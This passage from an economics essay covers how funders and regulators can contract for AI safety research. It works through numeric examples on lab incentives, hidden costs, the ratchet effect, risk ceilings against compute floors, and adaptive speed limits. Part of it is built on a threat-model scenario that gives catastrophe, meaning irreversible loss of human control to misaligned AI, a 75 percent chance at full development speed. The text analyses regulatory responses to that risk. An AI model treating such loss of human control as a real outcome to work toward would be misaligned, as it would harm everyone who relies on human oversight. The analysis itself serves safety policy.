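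Suppose a familiar testing method has a 50 percent chance of finding a model's hidden fault in each of two years. A new method has a 30 percent chance in the first year. If it succeeds, it has a 90 percent chance in the second year. If it fails, the lab goes back to the familiar method. When the funder rewards success equally in both years, the lab expects 1 success from the familiar method and 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.92 from starting with the new one, so it stays with the familiar method. If the funder pays only for success in the second year, trying the new method first raises the lab's chance of being paid from 50 to 62 percent.

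The funder could go further and pay the most for a second-year success that follows a first-year failure, because labs that try the new method fail more often at first. But a lab that does nothing in the first year also fails, so the second-year reward has to be large enough to make experimenting worth the effort. If a year's work costs 1, the reward must be at least 1/0.12 = 8.33. Bergemann and Hege's advice suits a funder who mainly worries that the lab won't work, while Manso's is better when the main worry is that the lab will be too cautious.

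Wu's own model concerns how widely a lab searches. Solving a problem requires a valid approach, and the lab can pay to come up with new approaches at any time. Nobody knows how hard the problem is, so a failure may mean the approach was wrong or only that success takes longer than expected. The lab therefore does best to return to abandoned approaches after trying others, which it would never do if it knew the difficulty.

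When an investor owns part of the result, the lab tries too few approaches and spends too long on each, because it bears the cost of finding new ones but gets only a share of the benefit. Wu shows that if nobody learns about the difficulty during the project, the lab's share should fall over time. An approach added early improves the lab's chances in every later period, so the investor offers the largest share at the start to encourage the lab to find more approaches. This reason for falling rewards differs from Bergemann and Hege's, because the lab in Wu's model doesn't want to prolong the project.

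Learning has the opposite effect. As failures accumulate, both sides come to think the problem is hard, and the investor becomes willing to give the lab a larger share to keep it exploring. Together, the two effects can make the lab's share fall and then rise, or rise and then fall. In some cases the best contract tolerates early failure or even rewards it. For AI safety, early rewards should therefore be relatively high when researchers understand how hard a problem is but not which approach will work. The case for keeping some of the reward for later is stronger when the main unknown is how hard the problem is.

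### Rewards that encourage shortcuts

A lab that is rewarded for speed may take risks the funder can't see. *Optimal Project Management* (Bonatti, Cetemen and Toikka, 2026) models an agent who works toward a target and can switch to a riskier method. The riskier method brings faster progress but also a higher chance of a breakdown that ends the project. Both sides can see how far the project has come, but only the agent knows which method it used.

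When the project is far from its target, the best contract lets the agent take the risk and doesn't penalise breakdowns. The project isn't worth much at that stage, so losing it matters little compared with the time saved. Under some further assumptions, the contract changes at a single point of progress. Beyond it, the principal penalises breakdowns and pays less for progress, so the agent works less hard just after that point.

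Lower pay for progress helps because a shortcut then earns less, so a smaller penalty is enough to deter it. In Biais and colleagues' model, the penalty for neglecting precautions likewise depended on what the neglect earned. Here, halving the pay halves the penalty needed. Bonatti and colleagues assume an agent who dislikes risk and wants compensation for facing large penalties, so the principal has a reason to lower the reward as well.

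The advice to tolerate early shortcuts would be bad for some safety research. In Bonatti and colleagues' model, a breakdown destroys only the project. If a lab tests a dangerous AI model without proper containment, it can harm outsiders as much in the first month as in the last, so the funder should penalise the shortcut from the beginning. The advice better suits shortcuts that put only the lab's own work at risk, such as skipping a replication to reach a prototype sooner.

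The model also differs from Bergemann and Hege's on whether the two sides need a long contract. In its basic version, without the choice of a risky method, a series of short contracts does as well as a long one. The agent can borrow, make payments to the principal and always reach the target with enough work. Bergemann and Hege's entrepreneur has no money and may be working on something impossible, so she depends on an investor who has promised to keep paying through the discouraging later periods. A small safety group with a speculative idea is more like that entrepreneur, while a large lab building a tool it knows is feasible could manage with yearly contracts.

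## What if the lab knows more about what is coming?

When a funder negotiates with a lab, the lab may already know from its unreleased models how dangerous its next system will be and how well its safety methods work on that system. The funder can ask, but the lab has a reason to slant its answer, because the answer affects what the lab earns and what it has to do.

### A menu instead of a question

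Suppose the safety work in the running example costs either $6 million or $10 million. The lab knows which, but the funder thinks both are equally likely. As before, there is an even chance of danger, and late work leaves $12 million in expected harm. This lab pays nothing for harm, and an arbiter can confirm when the lab did the work and whether danger appeared.

If the funder promises to cover whatever cost the lab reports, the lab reports 10. Asking is therefore no better than offering every lab 10 for early work. The funder can do better by offering two contracts and letting the lab pick one:

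- $8 million for early work
- $10 million for late work, which the lab does only if danger appears

A lab with costs of $10 million would lose $2 million on early work, so it takes the late contract and breaks even. A lab with costs of $6 million would make $2 million from early work. It would make $4 million from late work, but only half the time, so its expected profit is the same. A slightly higher early payment makes it choose the early contract, and the funder can then tell a lab's costs from the contract the lab picks. The funder's average total, including harm, is ½ × 8 + ½ × 11 = $9.5 million, compared with $10 million for the single price.

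The menu saves money by delaying the expensive lab's work, even though that work ought to happen early. If the funder bought early work from both kinds of lab, the cheap one could pretend to be expensive and make 4 for certain. The delay costs the funder 1 if the lab is expensive and saves the funder 2 in rent if it is cheap.

A menu of contracts can also get a lab to reveal that it expects danger, if the payments are large enough. Suppose a lab privately believes there is an 80 percent chance that its next model is dangerous, and admitting this would delay the release at a cost of $50 million. A regulator offers it a choice of two contracts, one that pays B if an arbiter later finds the model dangerous and one that pays B if the arbiter finds it harmless. The lab expects to receive 0.8B from the first and 0.2B from the second, so revealing its belief is worthwhile only if the difference,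 0.6B, is at least $50 million. This means B must be at least about $83 million. That payment would also reward a lab for building a dangerous model, so an outside check on capabilities may be a better investment.

### An owner, a manager and the right to wait

Grenadier and Wang (2005), in *Investment Timing, Agency, and Information*, worked out the best menu for a principal who can choose any starting point. In their model, an owner can make one irreversible investment at cost K and leaves the timing to a manager. Everyone can see part of the project's value, P, which changes randomly over time. Only the manager sees the rest, θ, which is either high (θ₁) or low (θ₂). The investment yields P + θ − K.

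The owner and the manager sign the contract before the manager knows θ. He can then put in effort that the owner can't see, which raises the chance of a good project, and he learns θ immediately afterward. He has limited liability, so his wage can't be negative, and he can walk away. If the project is good, he can claim that it is poor and keep the difference, θ₁ − θ₂.

If the owner knew everything, she would invest once P reached

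β/(β − 1) × (K − θ),

where β/(β − 1) is McDonald and Siegel's multiple for the value of waiting, so a good project should start sooner than a poor one.

Delegation splits the right to invest into two options. When the manager invests, the owner's option pays P + θ − K − w, where w is the manager's wage, and the manager's option pays w. The two add up to the payoff of the whole project, but the manager chooses when to invest based only on his own. Because he gets only part of the payoff, waiting is worth more to him than to the owner.

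The owner therefore offers a wage w₁ for investing when P reaches P₁, and nothing beyond permission to proceed for investing at a later point P₂. A manager with a good project could wait until P₂, present the project as poor and pocket the difference. To prevent this, the wage has to be at least

w₁ = (P₁/P₂)^β × (θ₁ − θ₂),

where the first factor discounts money that arrives at P₂ back to the moment P reaches P₁. The further off P₂ is, the less the manager gains by pretending and the lower the wage can be.

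Suppose the multiple is 2 (so β is 2), the cost is 10, and the private value is 4 for a good project and 2 for a poor one. The ideal starting points are 2 × (10 − 4) = 12 and 2 × (10 − 2) = 16. If the owner used these, the wage for a good project would be (12/16)² × 2 = 1.125. Moving the later start to 20 cuts the wage to 0.72, a saving of 0.405. It also lowers the value of a poor project, measured when P first reaches 12, from 4.5 to 4.32, a loss of 0.18. Good and poor projects are equally likely, so the saving outweighs the loss and the owner delays the poor project.

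When effort is cheap to motivate and hidden information is the only problem, Grenadier and Wang prove that the best later start is

P₂ = β/(β − 1) × [K − θ₂ + (θ₁ − θ₂) × q/(1 − q)],

where q is the chance of a good project. Here that gives 2 × (10 − 2 + 2) = 20. The good project still starts at 12. Only the poor one starts late, and the delay grows as good projects become more common, because the owner then pays the wage more often.

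### Effort and impatience

Hidden effort reduces the delay. The manager works to find a good project only if the wage for one is high enough, and a high wage also gives him less reason to pretend that the project is poor. With the same numbers:

| Wage needed to motivate effort | When a poor project starts |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.72 | P = 20 |
| 0.90 | P = 17.9 |
| 1.125 to 2 | P = 16, the ideal point |

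Above 2, the owner does best to give up on effort. A funder who already pays a lab well for finding good safety methods may therefore have less trouble with its timing.

Impatient managers invest sooner. Grenadier and Wang give several reasons for impatience, including wanting to run something bigger and the chance of losing the job. The earlier example used an interest rate of 2 percent and a variance of 0.02, which give the multiple of 2. If the manager also has a 10 percent chance of leaving each year, and hidden information is again the only problem, Grenadier and Wang's equations give about 11.5 and 18.9 for the two starting points.

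The good project now starts too early. A later wage is worth less to a manager who may be gone by then, so waiting for 12 would require a higher wage, and the owner accepts a slightly early start instead. The poor project still starts late, but by less, because a shorter delay is enough to deter an impatient manager from pretending.

Staff turnover or a coming election could have the same effect on a safety programme. If the people in charge are rewarded when the programme launches, they may launch it before they know which research is worth doing. If the lab has to spend first and is paid only years later, impatience can instead make it delay the work.

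### Where the analogy strains

For AI, "investment" can mean starting a costly safety programme, and P can be the part of its benefit that outsiders can estimate from a capability indicator, such as test scores. Grenadier and Wang note that the model works the same way if the manager's secret is the cost, so the private value can be treated as a saving. The programme's true cost is then 6 or 8. A lab whose methods work well needs only 6, but it can claim 8 and spend the other 2 on products. To discourage this, the contract makes labs with less effective methods wait until the indicator reaches 20.

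This would be poor policy if people could be hurt while the indicator climbed from 16 to 20. In the model, waiting only postpones a profit. A regulator who also counted the harm would accept a higher rent to shorten the delay.

The model also works only if P grows more slowly than the interest rate, because otherwise waiting would always be better. Many capability scores have risen much faster than that, so raw scores are unsuitable for the formula. The manager in the model also can't influence P, whereas a lab raises the indicator by training stronger models.

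Finally, the owner has to be able to tell that the investment has begun. A lab can announce a safety programme, name a director and assign hardly anyone to it. In *Investment Timing Decisions of Managers under Endogenous Contracts*, Hori and Osano (2011) consider a manager whose effort at the start can't be observed and whose project may fail anyway. The owner therefore has to tie pay to the firm's later value, for example by giving the manager shares, rather than to the start of the project. The project starts late even if the manager has no private information, and later still if the effort is more burdensome for him or failure is more likely. Paying a lab for the later results of its safety work would probably also leave some delay.

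### Why a lab hides that safety is cheap

The menu in the running example works for a single purchase. Suppose the lab knows that the funder will want similar work next year and that the work will cost the same. If a cheap lab takes the early contract this year, the funder learns its cost and offers only 6 next year. If the lab pretends to be an expensive one, the funder offers 10 for early work next year, and the lab makes a profit of 4.

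To make up for that, the early payment has to rise from 8 to 12. But at 12 an expensive lab also takes the early contract, makes 2 and turns down the offer of 6 next year. Raising the late payment doesn't help, because the cheap lab gains as much from the increase by pretending to be expensive as the expensive lab gains by being honest. No pair of prices gets early work from the cheap lab and late work from the expensive one.

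Economists call this the ratchet effect. Good performance today leads to stricter terms tomorrow, so the agent holds back. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) models it with a central planner and a factory that is either productive or unproductive. A productive factory that produces less takes a loss now but gains easier terms later. It hides its productivity if the loss is small compared with the gain, reveals it if the loss is large, and hides it some of the time if the loss is in between.

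The planner can make hiding more expensive by paying a larger bonus per unit of output. Freixas and colleagues show that, as long as a larger bonus does make hiding costlier, the first-period bonus should be at least as high as it would be without a second period. A funder could therefore pay generously for each safety test completed at the beginning, so that a lab that holds back gives up a lot of money. The problem also shrinks when the future matters less. In the example, suitable prices would exist again if the lab thought the funder was less than 50% likely to return.

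The result is worse when there are many possible levels of efficiency. In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, Laffont and Tirole (1985) studied a regulator that sees a firm's costs but not its efficiency or effort, and that can't promise to ignore what it learns. They proved that no first-period payment scheme gets every type of firm to reveal itself. A firm that imitates a slightly less efficient one loses almost nothing now, because it moves only slightly from its best choice, but it gains a definite rent later. The published article, Tirole and Laffont (1988), also assumes that the firm can quit after the first period, as the expensive lab does in the example.

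Laffont and Tirole find that when firms differ only slightly, the regulator can hardly do better than set one cost target for all of them. The more efficient firms can then meet the target with less effort, while the least efficient work harder than is ideal. Requiring every lab to spend four weeks on testing would have much the same effect.

Some of the evidence for the ratchet effect comes from factory work. Laffont and Tirole quote an account of workers who doubted that management would keep paying the same piece rate to anyone who earned far more than the standard. A lab could similarly worry that if it shows it can finish a month of safety tests in a week, the regulator may ask for four times as many.

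The lab can gain an information advantage even if it starts out knowing no more than the funder. Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* assumes that neither side initially knows how hard the job is. If the agent secretly shirks, the principal comes to think the job is hard and offers him better terms later. Similarly, in the research contracts, a lab that skipped effort was left privately optimistic. Stronger incentives can deter shirking, but they may make the agent overwork now, because he can quit later if the principal concludes that the job is easy.

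In the running example, the funder could solve the problem by promising not to use the information. It could then offer the same menu in both years, for a total of $19 million. Without that promise, it can pay every lab $10 million this year, learn nothing and use the menu next year, for a total of $19.5 million. Laffont and Tirole also prove that in their model, a regulator who can commit does best by repeating the one-period contract. They doubt that many regulators can commit, because one administration can't bind the next.

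### Signing before anyone knows

The funder could also sign before the lab learns its cost. It would offer a fixed $8 million for early work, whatever the cost turns out to be. The lab expects to spend that much on average, so it accepts and earns no rent, and the work always happens early. The funder pays $1.5 million less than the menu would cost it.

But if the cost turns out to be $10 million, the lab loses $2 million and would rather walk away. A $2 million deposit, forfeited if the lab leaves, is enough to keep it in the contract. If the lab has no money for a deposit, the funder must pay it rent again. The same lack of money is why the owner in Grenadier and Wang's model faces delay, even though her manager signs before he has any private information. If he had enough money, he could buy the project from her at the start and would then start it at the best time.

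A fixed price also leaves the lab with all the risk from uncertain costs, and a small lab might want extra pay for bearing it. Early contracts can also share risks. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some agreements are possible only while neither side knows how things will turn out, just as a house owner can buy insurance against lightning only before it strikes. The article is about dividing wealth and power after AGI, but its reasoning also applies to safety contracts. Both sides can gain even if they agree about the odds, because they value resources differently in different outcomes or because both would accept less on average to avoid a terrible one.

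Its main example is a race between the United States and China in which the winner gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser gets 1. If each side values resources logarithmically and the odds are even, each would accept a guaranteed 100 units instead of the gamble, which leaves 9,800 to share. At odds of 90 to 10, only about 6,000 units are left, and at 99 to 1 about 880. News can push the odds either way, but Forethought shows that waiting never raises the expected surplus, because the surplus falls more when the odds move toward certainty than it rises when they move toward even.

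A foundation and a lab could make a similar trade between outcomes. Suppose the foundation values safety research three times as highly if the danger proves real. The lab promises $10 million of compute for safety research if the danger is real, and the foundation promises the lab $11 million if it isn't. If both outcomes are equally likely, the lab gains $0.5 million on average, and the foundation gains $9.5 million by its own valuation. Once everyone knows that the danger is real, the lab has no reason to give the compute away. The lab would also ask for more than $11 million at the outset if it expected its chips to be worth more in a dangerous world, which seems likely.

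The trade fails if the lab already knows more than the foundation. A lab that privately puts the chance of danger at 20 percent expects to gain $6.8 million and signs, while one that puts it at 80 percent expects to lose $5.8 million and refuses. The foundation is left with only the labs that will probably never have to deliver, and by its own estimate it loses $2.8 million on each. The two sides therefore have to sign before the lab has tested the model, which may be long before the public has heard of it.

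Signing that early is risky because the terms may be wrong. The work described in the $8 million contract might prove useless, and the funder would then have to buy late work instead, at an average cost of $11 million including harm. If the chance of this is above about 14 percent, the funder would do better to wait until it knows what to ask for and then offer the menu.

Forethought worries mainly about bets that were foolish when they were made, rather than bets that someone merely loses. It suggests letting an arbiter cancel agreements that were clearly misjudged when signed, and capping what anyone can stake at perhaps a tenth of their future resources. A lab could similarly promise a limited share of its compute instead of a particular research programme. These safeguards don't stop a party from ignoring the agreement once it becomes strong enough, a problem that a reader raised in response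 to Forethought's shorter article, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*.

The two sides could also sign for a limited time. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew what the continent's resources would be worth. But Forethought warns that whichever side is stronger at the review will dictate the new terms, and that both sides may race to become stronger before then. A lab might find it easiest to do this by spending those years on capabilities.

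## What can a regulator promise before it knows how productive safety work is?

The contracts in the previous sections assumed that the funder knew the odds. It might not know the lab's costs, but it knew how much harm would remain if the safety work was done late. In reality nobody knows this. A regulator can respond by setting a rule instead of a payment, and its promise will hold however productive safety work turns out to be if it designs the rule for the worst case it can't rule out.

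### A ceiling and a deadline

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan studies a regulator that wants to make two promises about frontier AI. The first is a risk ceiling, which caps the risk of catastrophe in any month, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The second is a development deadline, which requires that no capability arrive more than a set number of months later than it would have without regulation. Longer delays could let a rival take the lead.

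Gan measures danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which catastrophe occurs if it hasn't already. Hazards add up over time, and a total of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), so a total of 1.386 means a 75 percent chance. State hazard comes from operating a model and accumulates with every month of use. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model and depends on how far the lab advances, not how fast.

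Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces both:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S).

Each 0.69 added to S halves the hazard. Gan expresses safety productivity, a, relative to a best guess of a = 1, so at a = 0.5 the same research adds half as much knowledge. The regulator knows how dangerous each model would be without protection, but it knows only a lower bound on a.

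The numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The example begins when AI fully automates software engineering. If development continues at full speed, AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks arrives 18 months later, and the chance of catastrophe along the way is 75 percent. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance would fall to about 40 percent. Gan treats that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to achieve it. At that productivity, a month of research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

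These inputs are one group's judgments, and equating the assessment regime with a pause is Gan's own assumption. Other estimates of the danger are much lower. Gan cites forecasters who see a 25 percent chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent.

### The minimum learning time

The last model is the most dangerous. Without any safety knowledge, its state hazard would be 2.82 a month, a rate at which catastrophe would take about eleven days on average. The ceiling in the scenario is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. The lab therefore has to cut the hazard 57-fold, which requires

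S ≥ ln(2.82/0.0492) ≈ 4.05,

or nearly six halvings.

There is a limit to how fast the lab can learn. At full speed it gives 5 percent of its compute to safety research. Giving it all of the compute multiplies the input by 20 but the rate of learning by only 2.74, because Gan assumes that half of normal learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half has diminishing returns. At fitted productivity, the fastest possible rate is 0.236 a month. The minimum learning time is the required reduction divided by this rate:

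4.05/(0.236 × a) = 17.2/a months.

The deadline allows 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. At the fitted productivity, the required learning takes 17.2 months, which fits easily. If a, the productivity relative to that fitted value, is below 17.2/30 (about 0.57), no rule can keep both promises. Pausing or reordering research doesn't help, because the lab still has to produce the knowledge and can't produce it any faster.

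By the same formula, a regulator that can't rule out that productivity is only half the fitted value would have to allow at least 16.4 months of delay instead of 12, or raise the hazard ceiling to at least 0.082 a month. If productivity could be arbitrarily close to zero, the regulator couldn't guarantee any ceiling below the final model's unprotected hazard.

The formula is a theorem, but the threshold of 0.57 depends on the scenario. Gan finds that a lower starting chance of catastrophe leaves the threshold unchanged, but only because the ceiling falls in proportion. If the chance at full speed were 25 percent and the ceiling stayed at 0.0492, the threshold would drop to about 0.35. Gan calculates that the threshold would be 0.50 if full-speed development took 36 months instead of 18.

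### Learning first

The minimum learning time is based on the lab giving all its compute to safety throughout, which would leave none for building the next model. Gan therefore constructs a plan that a lab could carry out, called learn-then-replay. For the first 12 months, the lab puts all its compute into safety research and doesn't advance its models. Then it follows its original development path a year late.

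The plan works because compute keeps growing. Gan assumes it doubles every six months, so after a year the lab has four times as much. The lab can then run its original research programme with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 and put the remaining 87.5 percent into safety, with every capability arriving exactly 12 months late.

With learn-then-replay, the regulator can keep both promises at any productivity of 0.69 or higher. Gan's results don't settle whether some other plan would work between 0.57 and 0.69. Most of that gap comes from step hazard, which the minimum learning time doesn't include. At full pace, step hazard doubles the hazard of the last model, so the lab has to halve it one more time.

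At a productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. This understates the improvement, because the 75 percent is calculated at the fitted productivity, and full speed would be more dangerous if research were less productive.

Customers receive nothing until month 30. They lose 13 percent of the value of the lab's services over five years, but all of it over the first two. The five-year figure looks small because the services become much more valuable later. The lab in Gan's model obeys the regulator, but a real lab would have to survive two and a half years without selling anything. Many would leave the market first, so a regulator would probably have to finance the plan as well as order it.

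Better evidence about productivity would let the regulator make its promise with a smaller loss of value. If it could rule out productivity below the fitted value, the plan of this type with the smallest loss would need only 7.5 months of learning. The lab would then give 21 percent of its compute to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. The five-year loss would fall to 4.1 percent, although customers would still lose about half of the first two years' value. At fitted productivity, this plan would leave an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 2 percent after the full year of learning.

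All of this assumes that what researchers learn from early models protects later ones. If half of that knowledge became useless by the end, learn-then-replay would need a productivity of 1.07, more than the fitted value. The methods in Chen and colleagues' experiment carried over to somewhat larger models, but the models in Gan's scenario change far more.

### Early and late pauses

During a pause the lab learns, but its current model stays in use. Let m be the knowledge that a month's pause adds, A the total hazard still ahead and w the monthly hazard of standing still. If development later continues just as it would have, a short pause is worth

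mA − w

per month, in hazard removed. At the start of the scenario this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117. The value falls as development proceeds and turns negative at about month 16 of 18. By then the current model is already dangerous, and little hazard lies ahead for new knowledge to reduce.

Under the scenario's assumptions, the best time for a 12-month pause is therefore at the very beginning. If the lab moves its capability compute into safety research during the pause, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 percent.

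To test the argument that later research is better, Gan lets productivity triple over the 18 months. The best start is still month 0. If productivity stays constant but half of early knowledge fades, the best start moves to month 2.1, with almost no gain. Waiting clearly helps only when productivity triples and half of early knowledge fades. The best start is then month 9.2, and the pause leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 30 percent.

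A ceiling on the monthly hazard restricts the choice further, since a late pause can't undo a month in which the hazard was already too high. Suppose both effects hold and the ceiling is 0.15 a month, three times the scenario's ceiling of 0.05. Only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 satisfy it. Earlier pauses don't produce enough lasting knowledge to protect the final models, and later ones start after the hazard has passed the ceiling. Under the scenario's own ceiling, no 12-month pause of this kind works, because the lab goes back to devoting its usual 5 percent to safety research afterward.

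An early pause can help even if safety research achieves nothing. Compute accumulates during the pause, so the lab later spends less time at each dangerous capability level. In the scenario, an early pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, while a pause that starts after month 12.8 raises it. This result assumes that rapid progress is no more dangerous per step than slow progress. If rapid progress is more dangerous, catching up after a pause could cancel the gain.

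### Fixing the risk or fixing the dates

In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman compared two ways to control something like pollution when the cost of reducing it is uncertain. A tax sets the price of each ton but leaves the number of tons uncertain, while a cap limits the tons without settling what it will cost to meet the limit. The payments in earlier sections resemble the tax, because the funder knows what it is offering but not how much work the offer will buy, or when.

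Gan applies the same distinction to rules for AI labs. A ceiling fixes the hazard, so development takes longer if safety research proves weak. The alternative is to set compute floors, which reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research and leave the rest for capability research. Because the speed of development depends only on compute, floors fix the development dates but leave the risk uncertain.

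Gan simulates both rules. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, and a lab that reaches it slows down just enough to stay within it and moves the freed compute into safety. The floors reserve 25 percent of compute for safety and leave 7.7 percent for capability research. Gan set both rules to cause 12 months of delay at fitted productivity, and assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed in every row.

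| Safety productivity | Delay under the ceiling (months) | Chance of catastrophe under the ceiling | Delay under the floors (months) | Chance of catastrophe under the floors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted value | 12 | 65% | 12 | 16% |
| Half of it | 25 | 82% | 12 | 40% |
| A quarter of it | 52 | 95% | 12 | 60% |

When research is weak, the ceiling makes catastrophe more likely than no rule at all, because a moderate hazard lasting years adds up to more risk than a high one lasting weeks. This result depends partly on how Gan varies productivity. If the models stay equally dangerous and only the research gets worse, the ceiling lowers the risk at half productivity from 93.5 percent at full speed to 88.1 percent, but it still misses the deadline by a wide margin, with almost 33 months of delay. Floors would also raise the chance of catastrophe, by about 5 points, if safety research achieved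 nothing, because the lab would spend longer at each dangerous level.

Even at fitted productivity, the ceiling leaves a 65 percent risk, while learn-then-replay leaves 2 percent under the same ceiling and with the same delay. The risks differ because the simulated lab continues at full speed for about 13 months, until the hazard reaches the ceiling, and only then does more safety work. A monthly ceiling allows this deferral. Over 30 months at the scenario's ceiling, it guarantees only that the chance of catastrophe stays below 77 percent, which is no better than full speed. To get early work, a regulator would have to limit the total hazard over the whole period or require the early research directly.

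### Compute shares chosen in advance

Fixed shares have the advantage that the regulator can choose them without knowing exactly how safety research works. In the companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan tests how much worse the regulator does without this knowledge. The regulator commits to constant shares of compute for capability research, safety research and customers. It cannot reduce customers' services over the 18 months by more than 11.5 percent, about two months' worth, or delay any capability by more than a year.

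Gan considers 13 versions of safety research that differ in, among other things, how productive the research is, how well knowledge carries over to stronger models and whether danger continues at the end. In each version, the regulator's regret is how much higher the chance of catastrophe is under its rule than under the rule it would have chosen had it known the truth. If its rule leaves a 58 percent risk and the better-informed rule would have left 57 percent, the regret is one percentage point. The regulator picks the shares that make its largest regret across the 13 versions as small as possible.

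In ten of the versions, the regret is at most 0.15 points. In the other three, safety research also speeds up capability research (a spillover), and the regret reaches 5.9 points if all the compute that capability research frees at the end can serve customers. Without a spillover, the regulator knows in advance how much customers will lose under each rule, and nearly the same rule is best however productive safety research is. With a spillover, the same shares cause less delay and customers lose less than the regulator expected, so an informed regulator would have used the difference for more safety research. Learning whether there is a spillover would eliminate the largest regret, but learning whether productivity is low wouldn't reduce it.

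This is consistent with the value of evidence about productivity in Gan's first paper, because the regulator there has promised a particular level of risk, while here it promises only to do the best it can within a budget. The remaining risk can still be high. At fitted productivity, the largest constant safety share that customers can fund within the budget is 14.8 percent, which lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 58 percent. The regret figures compare the rule only with other constant shares on a grid, so a more flexible rule could do better.

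Varying the shares over time does help. A rule that starts with 26 percent of compute in safety and returns to 5 percent about a third of the way through the capability range leaves a 52 percent risk with the same loss to customers. Customers give up less when safety work is done early, because the lab has less compute and weaker models then, and the knowledge gained protects against nearly all of the danger to come.

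Gan also asks whether the compute should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from research delays the better models that customers are waiting for, but taking it from customers does more harm the less they have left. In the scenario, it should come from research if research uses more than about 64 percent of all compute. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, which suggests taking it from research. But this figure includes free users and internal use, so research's true share could be below 64 percent.

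Gan's two papers are preprints that have not been peer reviewed. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulations, and reports checking all the output. The arithmetic behind the minimum learning time is easy to verify by hand, but the simulated risks are harder to check.

### A speed limit that follows the news

Gan's regulator knows how dangerous the technology is but not how well research will protect against it. In *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), the regulator doesn't know whether the technology is beneficial or harmful, what the firm developing it will find out, or how much the firm cares about harm to others.

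People can learn about the technology by scaling it up and seeing what happens, or by waiting for new evidence. Scaling up is risky because the firm can't reverse it, while waiting delays the benefits. The two can also interact, for instance when a side effect shows up only after a product has been in use for some time.

An invented example with two years and three possible scales shows how their rule works. At full scale, a technology brings society 10 a year if it is safe and costs it 30 a year if it is dangerous. A pilot at one tenth of that scale brings 1 or costs 3. The chance of danger is 30 percent, and a year of the pilot reveals the truth. For society, the expected totals over two years are:

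- full scale at once: 2 × (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30) = −4
- a pilot, then full scale if it proves safe: (0.7 − 0.9) + (7 − 0.9) = 5.9
- no deployment: 0

The second year of the pilot plan still includes a loss of 0.9, because the firm can't withdraw the pilot if the technology proves dangerous.

Society would choose the pilot. Suppose the firm receives all the gains but bears only a third of the losses. It expects 8 from going to full scale at once and 7.1 from starting with a pilot, so it skips the pilot.

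Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator works out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology and had only public information, then sets that path as an upper limit. In the example, the limit is one tenth of full scale in the first year. It rises to full scale in the second year if the pilot goes well and otherwise stays at one tenth. The firm may always go more slowly.

They prove that this adaptive speed limit gives the best possible worst-case guarantee. If the firm knows no more than the regulator, no rule can produce more than 5.9, which is what the regulator would get by steering the technology itself. Under the speed limit, society never expects less than 5.9. A firm with private information might go more slowly than the limit allows, but only if it has seen or expects bad news. Since the firm cares less about losses, relative to gains, than society does, society would also have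 held back after any news bad enough to hold back the firm. If the firm learned the truth from private tests at the outset, it would run the pilot only when the technology was safe, and society would expect 0.7 × 11 = 7.7.

A tax wouldn't give the same guarantee, because however high it was, some firm would gain enough by skipping the pilot to pay it and go ahead. The firm in the example gains 0.9 by skipping the pilot, so a tax of 1 would stop it. But a firm that bore none of the losses would gain 6.3, and one that also captured ten times the gains would gain 63.

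If the firm knew the truth at the outset and faced no limit, it would go straight to full scale when the technology was safe, and society would expect 14 instead of 7.7. The regulator gives up this possible gain to secure the guarantee, because it can't tell an informed firm from a reckless one. The guarantee also depends on the regulator's own options. If no pilot were possible and no news were coming, the regulator in the example would ban the technology and could guarantee no more than 0.

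### Why the regulator would keep to the limit

Earlier sections described many rules that a regulator would later want to change, such as a deadline for funding or a promise to ignore what it had learned about a lab's costs. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where switching to another rule would do at least as well against every kind of firm and better against some.

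Other rules offer the same worst-case guarantee as the speed limit. They must all include the same hard limit and must not penalise the firm for going all the way up to it, but they could, for example, pay the firm a bonus for reaching it. The bonus doesn't weaken the guarantee, but the regulator would later want to cancel it, because a firm with private bad news would be more willing to stop early without it. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that when there is a finite number of possible scales, the speed limit without any payments is the only rule that both offers the best guarantee and is one the regulator would never want to change.

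This is an unusual advantage in a field where so much depends on commitment, but it applies only to a regulator whose aims stay the same. A new government could still raise the limit if it cared less about the danger or feared a rival.

The proof also requires the firm to be more willing than society to take risks, so that the firm's caution is always good for society. But a lab might hold back a useful model because it would compete with the lab's own products, and society could then get less than the guarantee. Like Gan's papers, Koh and Sanguanmoo's paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. It leaves open where the limits should be and who should set them.

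The firm in this model also never does any safety work, which matters more to a principal that wants to buy it. In one extension, a dangerous technology can become safe over time, perhaps because researchers find a remedy, and this happens no faster at larger scales. Slower growth then allows more time for a remedy, but the rule gives the lab no reason to look for one. A regulator could try to change this by raising the limit only when new safety results justify it. A lab that wanted to grow would then have a reason to produce those results early, but also to make weak results look strong.

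## What can the contract measure?

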